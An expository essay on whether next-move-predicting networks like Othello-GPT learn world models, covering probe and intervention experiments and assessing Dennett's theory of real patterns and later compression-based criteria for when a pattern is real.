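# Real patterns and instrumentalism about learned world models in neural networks

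## What was found inside the networks and why its meaning is disputed

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a world model is an encoding inside the network from which someone could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the training data. If the data are lists of moves in a board game, the hidden state is the position on the board. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, the same phrase means an explicit model of how an environment changes. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, think that a shared working definition like the first resolves part of the disagreement over whether networks have world models.

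Much of the remaining dispute is philosophical. Since 2022 researchers have decoded board positions, and later the locations of cities, from networks that learned only to predict the next item in a sequence. They commonly report that the network "represents" the board or the city. Whether it does depends on what representation requires, which philosophers of mind have long debated about brains. One idea from that debate is Daniel Dennett's notion of a real pattern, a regularity whose description is shorter than a verbatim record of the data. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) uses this idea to argue that the structures linguists describe can be real in a language model even if no hard-coded circuit corresponds to them.

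"Encoding" is a safer word than "representation" for what the researchers decoded. Calling it a representation implies that it is an inner state that is about something and can be correct or incorrect about it. That claim is disputed, and "encoding" leaves it open.

### Predicting the next item

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple function to it and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer for one example after another, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. The numbers that the nodes compute, called activations, change with the input, and the dispute is mostly about them.

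A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones so far, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_i−1). After "To be or not to", for example, a model might put the highest probability on "be" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The same procedure works when the tokens represent something other than words, such as moves in a game.

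Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer revises that vector by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. In a network that predicts the next token, this information comes only from earlier tokens. The vector at the latest position therefore gradually gathers what the network has extracted from the sequence so far, which makes it the natural place to look for a world model.

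A network trained in this way could still contain a model of the situation behind the tokens. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a network does nothing but predict tokens and so cannot contain a model of anything. This inference confuses the learning objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. A network could lower its prediction error by storing a long list of which items tend to follow which or, in some domains, by working out the situation behind the items. The objective does not determine which of these a given network learned, so researchers have to examine its internals to find out.

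### Othello-GPT

Games are a good place to check, because the experimenter knows the hidden state exactly. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on written records of chess games and used the predicted moves to test whether the networks kept track of the pieces. They did not examine what form any such tracking took inside the networks. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a network trained on a simpler game, Othello. Their network, Othello-GPT, has been the standard example since.

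Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, starting with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

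The flipping matters for the experiment. A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, since a square stays occupied once a player has used it. But moves elsewhere on the board may have flipped a disc several times, so the only way to get its colour right in general is to work through the consequences of the moves.

Li and colleagues gave the network only the lists. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). These words are arbitrary labels to the network, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 lies next to B4, what the rules and colours are, or that there is a board. For the main version, they generated 20 million games by choosing among legal moves at random. For a second version, they collected about 140,000 games from championship play. The network has eight layers, and its vector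 at each position holds 512 numbers. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, put its size at 25.3 million parameters, far smaller than a commercial language model.

Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move, whereas game-playing systems such as AlphaZero were given the board and the rules and trained to win. In the random games every legal move was equally likely, so the best possible prediction spread probability evenly over the legal moves and gave none to illegal ones.

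The network learned the rules very well, though not perfectly. On games it had not seen, its single most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games, and 5.17% of the time after training on championship games. Before training, the figure was 93.29%. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability on illegal moves, and found that it rises during the game to about 7% by move 58.

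Memorising game sequences cannot explain the network's performance. Othello has far too many possible games for that, and Li and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They trained a fresh copy of the network without the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and then tested it on sequences from that quarter. The error rate was 0.02%. These sequences were new to the network, though some of the boards may have been familiar, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

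### Probes and interventions

Good predictions do not show how the network makes them. To find out whether anything inside the network corresponds to the board, Li and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, probes are now among the most widely used tools for studying networks' internal workings.

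The researcher takes a large number of partial games and uses an ordinary program to work out the true board for each. The trained network then processes the same games, and the researcher records the 512 activations at some layer after the latest move. Without changing the network, the researcher trains the probe to predict from those 512 numbers whether a given square is black, white or empty, then tests it on positions that were not used in its training.

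Probes differ in how much calculation they can do. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A non-linear probe is a small neural network. The more a probe can compute, the more one may suspect that the probe itself worked out the board from some record of the moves. Li and colleagues recovered the board accurately only with non-linear probes. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then recovered it with linear probes by classifying discs as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player to move, instead of as black or white.

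A probe, however, shows only a correlation. The information it finds might have no effect on what the network predicts, and this seems to be true of at least one network. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT, down to a single layer. The one-layer network predicts legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe recovers the board from it roughly as well as from the first layer of the larger networks. Yet Hazineh et al. found that the one-layer network's predictions do not causally depend on the information the probe recovers, while those of the four-layer network do.

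Hazineh and colleagues could tell these networks apart because they used interventions as well as probes. In an intervention, researchers edit the activations to test whether the output changes as the decoded property implies it should. Suppose that after some sequence of moves the probe decodes a white disc on E6. The researchers alter the activations until the probe decodes a black one, let the network finish its calculation, and compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on each of the two boards. If the predictions fit the altered board, then the output depends on the activations that the probe was reading, or on something closely linked to them.

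Li and colleagues made the edit by holding the probe fixed and adjusting the activations x step by step, in the direction that most reduces the gap between the probe's output and the desired board. Nanda and colleagues used a linear probe and needed only one addition, x + αp, where p is the direction in activation space that the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty" and α sets the size of the change. Both teams edited several layers in succession, because later layers can otherwise use information from before the edit and undo some of it. With either method, the network then predicted mostly moves that are legal on the edited board, and Li and colleagues found this even for boards that no legal game can reach.

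Chawla and colleagues cite replications of these results with other architectures and training set-ups, and have also trained single networks on two games with conflicting rules. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) look for structure shared by the separate linear probes, given that squares and colours are distinct concepts. Cao and colleagues show that a probe can also distinguish legal from illegal moves.

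Two other cases recur in the dispute. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network on chess transcripts, decoded the board from it and edited its representation of the board, which suggests that the effect does not require artificial data. In the other case, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark decoded the coordinates of cities and landmarks from the activations of a full language model, Llama-2, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Agentic Large Language Models*. This case is harder to interpret than a board game. A list of Othello moves completely determines the board, so in a sense the board was already in the data. But cities exist independently of what people write about them, and it is a further question whether anything in a network trained on text can be about them.

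### The rival positions

Three people could agree on every measurement in the experiment on E6 and still interpret it differently. The first might say that the network represents the disc on E6 as white, and that the edit changed how the network represents the disc. The second might say that "represents" is a useful word because describing the network that way lets us predict its moves, and see no need to ask for more. The third might accept the correlation and the effect of the edit but deny that anything in the network is about E6 or anything else.

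Part of the dispute is over what "representation" means. Millière and Buckner observe that machine-learning researchers often call any activation pattern a representation if it correlates with a feature of the input. Philosophers usually require more, and they begin by distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a paper map, the vehicle is ink, and the content may be that the river runs north of the town. In Othello-GPT, the candidate vehicle is a direction in the network's 512-dimensional activation space, and the candidate content is that the disc on E6 is white.

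A state that could never misrepresent anything would hardly count as a representation. In an example from *Situated Neural Representations*, someone takes a horse for a cow in poor visibility, and whatever is going on in that person's head misrepresents the horse. There is no agreed account of how a physical system comes to have states that can misrepresent.

The available philosophical positions were mostly developed for brains. In *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) describe realism as the claims that representations exist, typically as physical states of the brain, and that they are useful in science. Both claims can also be made about a network's activations. Neel Nanda's post on the forum LessWrong, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation*, is close to realism in spirit when it concludes that the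 network "learned to model the underlying process that generated that data".

Instrumentalism treats descriptions in terms of representation as tools for prediction that need not be true of any inner state. Fictionalism is the version that treats them as useful fictions, as it can be useful to say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. Ramstead and colleagues treat the two as one position, which is reasonable for many purposes, though an instrumentalist may decline to say whether the descriptions are true, while a fictionalist holds that they are not literally true. Dennett's "mild realism" lies between realism and instrumentalism. It holds that beliefs are as real as the predictive patterns that talk of beliefs picks out.

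Eliminativists go further than instrumentalists and fictionalists and would drop the notion of inner representation from science. An eliminativist about Othello-GPT would describe only activations, correlations and effects on output.

Enactivists explain cognition by the interaction between an organism and its surroundings. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2012), the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a radical version, on which basic minds have no content and only minds shaped by language and shared practices do. They accept that an animal can be directed at its prey, but they treat this as an attitude of the whole organism that shows in its behavior, not as an inner state with content. They wrote about organisms, not networks such as Othello-GPT, but *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a related argument about language models. It calls a world model "a representation without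 a practice" and holds that the model's significance depends entirely on what people make of it.

### Why decoding does not settle it

All these camps can accept the experiments as they stand. A realist says that the probe found the vehicle. For an instrumentalist, the success of the probe and of the edits shows how well the description predicts, and prediction is the description's only purpose. Radical enactivists expect reliable covariation between inner and outer states, but they object that covariation falls short of content. The objection has some intuitive force. Skin darkens with exposure to the sun, so an observer could decode something about last month's weather from a person's arm, but as Ramstead and colleagues remark, few would say that the skin represents the weather. Roberts (2013), in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, makes the general point that we can learn from a reliable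 correlation when an inner state will occur, but not what the state means.

Interventions show that the encoding in Othello-GPT affects the network's output, but they do not establish what would make the encoding correct or incorrect. Suppose the state that the probe reads as "E6 is mine" also occurs in a few unusual positions where the disc on E6 is the opponent's. A realist will want to say that the network is wrong about E6 in those positions. But one could equally say that the state stands for "E6 is mine, or the position is one of these unusual ones", in which case it is always right. Both descriptions fit the same activations and the same effects on the output.

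Preferring the description on which there is an error requires a theory of content, an account of what makes a state about one thing rather than another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks whether the content of a vector in a network depends on its relation to the inputs, the outputs, or something else. Millière and Buckner think that decoding and intervention together cannot answer this. They think the usual answer appeals to function, so that a state is about whatever it is supposed to track, given the history of selection that produced it. For Othello-GPT, that history is its training, which rewarded legal predictions. The training games included E6 as a move, but never the colour of the disc on that square. The labels "mine" and "yours" came from researchers who already knew the rules of Othello.

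## Dennett's account of real patterns

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) started from a person who wants to predict what some system will do, whereas theories of content that appeal to function start from an inner state and its history. His starting point raises the questions of when it helps that person to describe the system as having beliefs and desires, and whether the beliefs and desires are real when it does. Dennett developed his answer to the second question over the next twenty years, and introduced the idea of a real pattern at the end of that period.

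### The physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett's first example was a chess computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the opponent would use the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the machine until it printed a reply. This would work in principle but would take far too long. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the hardware, assumes that every part works, and follows the program's instructions. This prediction fails if the machine breaks down. From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the computer as a rational agent that has information about the position and wants to win, and predicts that it will play the best move. This is riskier still, because it assumes a good design as well as a working machine. But the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for anyone, including their designers,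 to predict in practice from the other two stances.

People switch between stances constantly. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires physics. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) uses this example and also explains how to predict behavior from the intentional stance. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will pursue those wants in light of those beliefs.

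In 1971 Dennett treated the choice of stance as pragmatic. Someone playing against a chess computer could refuse the intentional stance and put up with losing, and Dennett did not say that a system predictable from that stance really has beliefs. By 1981 he held that any system whose behavior the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. Belief is then an objective matter, like infection with a virus, but only someone who adopts the strategy can detect it, which makes it sound more like having style or talent. It is not obvious that belief can be both. The view also risks counting too many things as believers, since Dennett applies the strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. He needed a measure of how much we gain by describing a system this way,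 and an account of what in the world that gain depends on.

### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett (1991) begins *Real Patterns* with a comparison he had used before, that beliefs are like centres of gravity. Peter Smith had objected that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and Fred Dretske that they are obviously real.

A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and other points can easily be defined just as exactly. One is the centre of population of the United States, which has as many inhabitants to the north as to the south and as many to the east as to the west. Another is "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the socks he has ever lost. All three have the same status as abstract objects, but centres of gravity help physicists describe real forces, and nobody has any use for the lost sock centre. Dennett sets aside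 whether abstract objects exist in general, and proposes that we call centres of gravity real because they are good abstract objects, worth learning about and using.

Dennett's realism about beliefs is comparative. He asks whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity, and leaves it to others to decide whether electrons are ultimately real. A reader who agrees with Smith that centres of gravity are useful fictions could therefore accept Dennett's whole argument and conclude that beliefs are useful fictions too.

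### Nine hundred dots

Dennett uses a case much simpler than belief to explain what makes some abstract objects better than others. He prints six rectangular frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that generates them alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which gives five black bars in each frame. He calls this pattern bar code. The program also adds random noise, in different amounts. Frame D is almost perfect. Frames A and C have 25% noise, and the bars are still visible. Frame F looks like nothing but noise.

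Someone could transmit any of these frames, patterned or not, as a bit map, which lists the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. For frame D, a much shorter message would do: ten rows of ninety, ten black followed by ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if nothing shorter than the verbatim record will reproduce it. Dennett adapts this definition to say that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

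The last clause makes the criterion objective, because whether a shorter description exists does not depend on whether anyone recognises the pattern. For Dennett, a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise, but observers differ greatly in what they do recognise. If we write each group of four bits in frame B as a hexadecimal digit, we no longer see any bars. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when someone has placed the same pieces at random. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss.

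The history of the data does not determine whether a pattern is real either. The same program produced all six frames, but noise has destroyed the bars in frame F, so bar code is not a real pattern there.

Later writers usually put the criterion in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K(S), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the string S. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, contrast a million tosses of a fair coin with the digits "01" repeated half a million times. A one-line program can output the second string, but a program for the first has to contain more or less the whole string. Gładziejewski (2025) points out in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that no procedure can compute K for every string. So although finding a short description shows that a pattern exists, failing to find one does not show that there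 is no pattern.

### The cost of noise in bits

Dennett does not work out how many bits each frame needs, but the calculation is easy. Suppose the receiver already knows the bar-code rule and a fraction p of the 900 dots break it. The sender then only has to identify the exceptions, and can do this by numbering all the dots and sending the number of each exception. Each number takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

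A better method uses the fact that the order of the list does not matter. If there are nine exceptions, there are about 10²¹ different sets of nine dots that they could be. Sender and receiver can agree in advance on an ordering of all these sets, and the sender then transmits only the place of the right one. The cost in bits is close to

900 · H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

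H is the binary entropy, the average information in a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability p. It rises from 0 when p is 0 to 1 when p is one half.

| Dots that break the rule | Number of exceptions | Efficient code | List of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 bits | 90 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 422 bits | 900 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 730 bits | 2,250 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 900 bits | 4,500 bits |

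At around 10% noise the list of positions is no longer shorter than the bit map, although the bars are still easy to see at 25%. With the efficient code, a frame with 25% noise leaves 170 bits for the rule, which should be ample for "ten black, ten white, repeat". At 40% noise the exceptions take 874 bits, and the rule might well need more than the remaining 26. But the sender has to state the rule only once, however large the frame. With ten times as many dots, about 260 bits would be left for the rule at 40% noise. A faint pattern can therefore be real in a large body of data but not in a small sample of it.

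Dennett's wording sometimes fits a list of exceptions and sometimes a more efficient code. He describes frame A as bar code with exceptions at dots 7, 8, 11 and so on, but such a list would be two and a half times as long as the bit map. He also says that a bar-code description of frame F would on average be only trivially longer than the bit map, which is true of the efficient code but badly wrong for the list. Neither point undermines his criterion, which requires only that some description be shorter than the bit map. One inefficient description that fails to compress the data is therefore no evidence that the pattern is absent.

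Statisticians use a version of the same sum to choose between models. The total description length of a model M for data D is L(M) + L(D|M), the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to recover the data from it. Gładziejewski illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110. The model "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits, ignoring the instruction to repeat, and gets ten digits wrong. The model "repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two wrong. At one bit per error, the totals are 12 and 10, against 16 for the string itself. Counting one bit per error is a generous simplification, however, because it takes 4 bits to say where in a string of 16 an error lies. At 4 bits per error, the second model also totals 16 and saves nothing. A third model, "repeat 01101110 twice", is better than both because it takes 8 bits and makes no errors, and it is available whether or not anyone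 has thought of it.

Too free a choice of code causes the opposite problem. A sender could call the frames A to F and transmit one letter. Dennett replies that a naming system has to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, and that the names would then need 900 bits. Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, shows that this reply is not enough, because every finite set of data is compressible on some machine. We can alter a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, so that it prints a stored string if the input begins with 1 and runs the rest of the input as before if it begins with 0. The altered machine can still produce anything the original could, with one extra bit of input, and it compresses the stored string to a single bit.

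Petersen recommends using a small machine with nothing special stored in it. He adds that any two standard machines disagree about the complexity of a string by at most a constant, the length of the program that one needs to imitate the other. He compares complexity, which is relative to a machine, to velocity, which is relative to a frame of reference but is not a matter of opinion. These replies are convincing for large bodies of data, where the constant hardly matters. For a frame of 900 dots, the constant could easily exceed the 170 bits at stake.

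### A chess player made of cells

Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life as an intermediate case between dots and beliefs. The game has no players and runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every step, a single rule sets each cell's next state according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on, and otherwise it will be off.

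Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly, cell by cell. At this level of description nothing moves. But certain groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that changes shape and, after four steps, reappears one cell further along the diagonal. An eater is a group that can destroy a glider in four steps and then recover its shape. Anyone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict large regions of the grid roughly and quickly, but has to add "usually" or "if nothing gets in the way", because stray cells can break up a glider.

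One can in principle assemble gliders and eaters into a universal machine. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would take about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

Dennett imagines this machine running a chess program and playing against itself. An observer who knows only Conway's rule has to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict what will happen. If the observer guesses that the machine is playing chess, and which streams of gliders stand for which moves, they can work out White's best move and predict that its stream will appear. The prediction may fail, because the program may play badly or debris may damage the machine, but it takes vastly less calculation. Dennett thinks we avoid just as much calculation whenever we predict that someone will duck if we throw a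 brick at them.

The example gives good reason to think that a high-level pattern can be real even when the lower-level facts determine everything and are fully visible, as the activations of a neural network are. It does less to show that such a pattern can exist without a matching structure inside the system, because the galactic chess player runs a program that presumably contains symbols for pieces and squares. A philosopher who thinks that beliefs must be inner structures could therefore accept the example. Dennett uses a different set of dots to argue against that philosopher.

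### Five positions on belief

Dennett calls Jerry Fodor's view "industrial-strength Realism". Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we dimly make out in people's behavior also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain, written in a language of thought. He would attribute our errors in predicting behavior to noise that obscures an orderly inner process, just as noise obscures the orderly printing of bars in Dennett's six frames.

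Dennett answers with three further frames. In the first, black dots are scattered around five central lines, densely near each line and more thinly away from it, with no edges. He then has a program repeatedly place a small window on the frame at random and recolour the dots inside it by majority vote. Stray dots gradually disappear and bars with fairly sharp edges emerge, although no step contained the rule "ten black, ten white". A careful observer could tell these bars from the earlier ones by the exact positions of their edges, but it may still be sensible to describe both as bar code. In the same way, the order in someone's beliefs could result from many small processes, none of which follows the rules of reasoning that we use to predict the person. Similarly, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, but nobody supposes that the principles are written down in the bird.

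Paul Churchland, an eliminative materialist, agrees that talk of beliefs predicts behavior very well, but he expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we will stop talking about beliefs. Dennett grants that a more detailed description will capture some of what we now treat as noise, since a full record of the neurons would capture everything. But a description that detailed is hardly shorter than the bit map, and nobody could use it. A better pattern might also be compact, but Dennett regards Churchland's confidence in one as a hunch and offers to bet against it.

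At the other extreme, Richard Rorty holds that the pattern exists only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett asks how Rorty would then distinguish talk of beliefs from astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. He remarks that people have grown rich by selling astrological patterns to others, but never by betting on them.

Dennett also uses betting to explain how two patterns can be real in the same data. Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a plain bar code pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says Jones's pattern is merely apparent. Jones replies that he would be broke if it were an illusion. Suppose Jones is wrong 25% of the time and the odds are even. He then gains an average of 50 cents per dollar staked,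 while Brown gains 90. If Jones's rule is simple enough that he can place twice as many bets as Brown, he ends up richer.

One could try to settle the disagreement between Brown and Jones by counting bits. Over 900 dots, Brown's exceptions take about 258 bits and Jones's take 730, so Brown's total description is shorter unless his rule takes over 470 bits more to state. Dennett counts both patterns as real, whichever description is shorter, because both are shorter than the bit map. Which one to use depends on how serious errors would be and how much calculation one can do. Scientists make the same choice when they use Newton's mechanics in place of Einstein's.

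Dennett disagrees here with Donald Davidson, whose realism is somewhat stronger than his own. Davidson compared two equally good interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the interpretations can differ in substance. Jones and Brown might each have a long record of predicting a woman named Ella's behavior well, yet Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones that she will not. If she does, Jones can treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. If neither can use the other's successes to improve his own scheme, there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was Ella's. This conclusion is hard to accept when the disagreement is about suicide, and it assumes that the two records stay equally good in the long run. Dennett claims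 only that this could happen, and that an interpretation can still be plainly wrong. The same problem can arise for trained networks if two different descriptions predict their behavior equally well.

### Patterns and causal power

Dennett holds that a belief can be a cause even if it is only a pattern in what someone does, and in footnote 22 he calls the opposite reading a misreading. He says that whoever finds a predictive pattern of the right sort has found a causal power, meaning a difference in the world that makes a later difference, which we can test by manipulating variables. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It draws a crowd in New York and a smaller one in Tokyo, because fewer passers-by in Tokyo will form the belief that lunch is free. Changing what readers take the sign to mean alters the size of the crowd much more than changing its colour or lettering,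 so beliefs are the right level at which to explain the crowd.

The step from prediction to causation in footnote 22 is rather quick. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down. The sign differs from the barometer because it passes the test by manipulation. A pattern that merely predicts may fail that test, as the encoding of the board in Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer Othello network did. The footnote is best understood as adding a second requirement, not implied by compression, that a pattern must meet before anyone credits it with causal power.

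At the end of "Real Patterns", Dennett asks whether his view is a sort of realism or a sort of instrumentalism, and declines to choose. He thinks "the view itself is clearer than either of the labels". It fits realism in that whether a description is more efficient than the bit map does not depend on us, and instrumentalism in that we choose which successful description to adopt, and how much noise to tolerate, to suit our purposes.

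### Ladyman and Ross's conditions

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross extended real patterns from beliefs to everything that science describes. They wanted to count fewer patterns as real than Dennett did, and to do so without depending on how much noise an observer will tolerate. Their definition has two conditions. First, the pattern must be projectible, meaning that one can use it to calculate cases not yet observed. Second, it must carry information about some data in a form that has less "logical depth" than the bit map, and no other real pattern of lower logical depth may allow a physically possible device to calculate those data. Logical depth is the number of steps that the shortest program for a string takes to produce it. The last clause of the second condition is meant to exclude redundant patterns, which we could leave out without losing any information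 about the world.

Suñé and Martínez argue that the definition fails to exclude redundant patterns. They restate it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity and give a counterexample. They join three random strings of 200 megabytes each into a string A, and the data D consists of A written out twice. The shortest program for D is then about 600 megabytes long. The first of the three strings, A₁, is a real pattern in D, because anyone who has it can describe the rest of D in about 400 megabytes. Now suppose Q is A₁ followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. Q is redundant, since A₁ is half as long and just as useful for describing D. But Q still counts as a real pattern, because the definition would exclude it only if something shorter than Q could produce all of D, and nothing shorter than about 600 megabytes can. In general, adding noise to a real pattern produces another real pattern under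 this definition, until the total length reaches the complexity of the data.

Their repair uses conditional complexity, K(D|P), the length of the shortest program that outputs D when given P as an input. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is a simpler pattern P such that K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P), meaning that Q doesn't shorten the description of D any further once we have P. A pattern is real if, for at least one dataset, it carries information and is not dispensable. This definition excludes the padded string and still counts A₁ as real.

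The repair does not force a choice between Jones and Brown. Jones's rule does not make Brown's dispensable, because Brown's carries information that Jones's lacks. Nor does Brown's rule make Jones's dispensable, because only a simpler pattern can do that, and Brown's is more complex. The repair thus removes padding but keeps genuine rivals, which is probably right. Suñé and Martínez also concede that one can make any random string real by writing it out twice and calling the result a data set. They say a definition of this kind is interesting only if the data come from actual research on the world.

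Compression within one body of data may be too weak a test. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman argues that the Game of Life misleads as a model of science because gliders show up in only one kind of data, the states of the cells. Scientists usually accept an object when several independent kinds of measurement agree about it. Physicists who had doubted that atoms exist accepted them when quite different methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number, which relates the weight of a substance to the number of its molecules. This standard is demanding for an encoding that has so far been found with only one kind of probe. It also goes beyond Dennett's criterion, which gliders already meet.

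### Short models and elaborate interpretations

In Dennett's dot example, a description counts only if the receiver can use it to rebuild the frame exactly, including the exceptions to the pattern. High-level models seldom meet that standard. Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, objects to extending the example to these models. Dennett treats them as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behavior because they are so much simpler. Millhouse argues that the practice of data science complicates this reading and undermines the usual justification for real patterns, and he suggests a revised research programme for defenders of real patterns.

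A simple model is not enough for compression, because the total description length is L(M) + L(D|M). The pressure of a gas takes very few bits to state, so L(M) is tiny, but knowing it barely reduces the immense number of bits needed to specify where every molecule is, which is L(D|M). Similarly, "White will take the rook" is a very short sentence, but it does not by itself determine the state of 10¹³ cells. The observer of the galactic chess player saves calculation in answering one question about the grid, which is different from compressing a record of the grid.

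A defender can reply that the relevant data are the moves, not the cells. A record of moves in a game between good players is easier to compress for someone who knows what the players are trying to do. But to get that record, the observer must first translate streams of gliders into chess notation, and with enough freedom in the translation one could find a chess game in almost anything. Millhouse proposes a measure for this in a later paper, "Really Real Patterns". According to a Santa Fe Institute research brief, he argues that the more complex the interpretation needed to find a pattern, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The brief cites a brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead salmon, a case in which the pattern came from the interpretation and was not in the measurements.

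On this proposal, the reality of a pattern comes in degrees, and the complexity of the interpretation is counted along with that of the model and its exceptions. This seems fair, and it applies directly to probes, which are themselves interpretations of activations. But it still faces the difficulty Petersen raised, because the complexity of an interpretation also depends on the language in which we state it.

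### Does the criterion exclude anything?

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that no repair will help. A set of data E can be written as A + R, where A is any string of the same length and R is whatever remains. Oceanographers use this freedom when they study the height of the sea. One pattern in their measurements is the bulge at the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. Another consists of broad hills and valleys that follow variations in gravity, so that the sea stands some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds account for smaller patterns. Each of these patterns counts as noise to someone studying another. Since there are infinitely many ways to split the data, McAllister asks what could distinguish patterns that correspond to structures in the world from those that do not.

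He thinks compression cannot distinguish real patterns from bogus ones. Suppose some structure in the world causes a pattern P, and P gives the shortest description of the data. If the structure stays the same but the other causes change, the noise changes too. With suitable noise, some bogus pattern will compress the data better than P, although the structure is still there and still produces P. He thinks prediction cannot distinguish them either, because a pattern that fits new data worse than old is still present in the new data, only with more noise, and any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary.

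McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, as he had already argued in *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data*. He reasons that the world causes all of the data, so it must cause every component of them. A component that one scientist discards may be evidence for another. For example, astronomers used to ignore the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records of starlight, until R. Elizabeth Griffin used those records to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

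The ozone example shows that noise can contain further patterns, as Brown's success at Jones's expense had already suggested, but it does not show that every component of the data has its own cause. Suppose we toss a coin for each measurement of the sea's height, record one metre for heads and zero for tails, and call the resulting series A. We can write the measurements as the sum of A and a remainder, as we could with any other series. Tossing the coins again would change both A and the remainder without any change in the sea, because the sea caused only the total and not the way we divided it.

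Compression does exclude A, the random string of coin tosses. Stating A takes as many bits as there are tosses, and the remainder is no easier to describe than the original data, so describing A and the remainder together takes more bits than the bit map. Most strings are excluded too, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Fewer than one string in five hundred can be shortened by ten bits or more. McAllister counts any component of the data as a pattern, whereas Dennett counts only what makes a shorter description possible.

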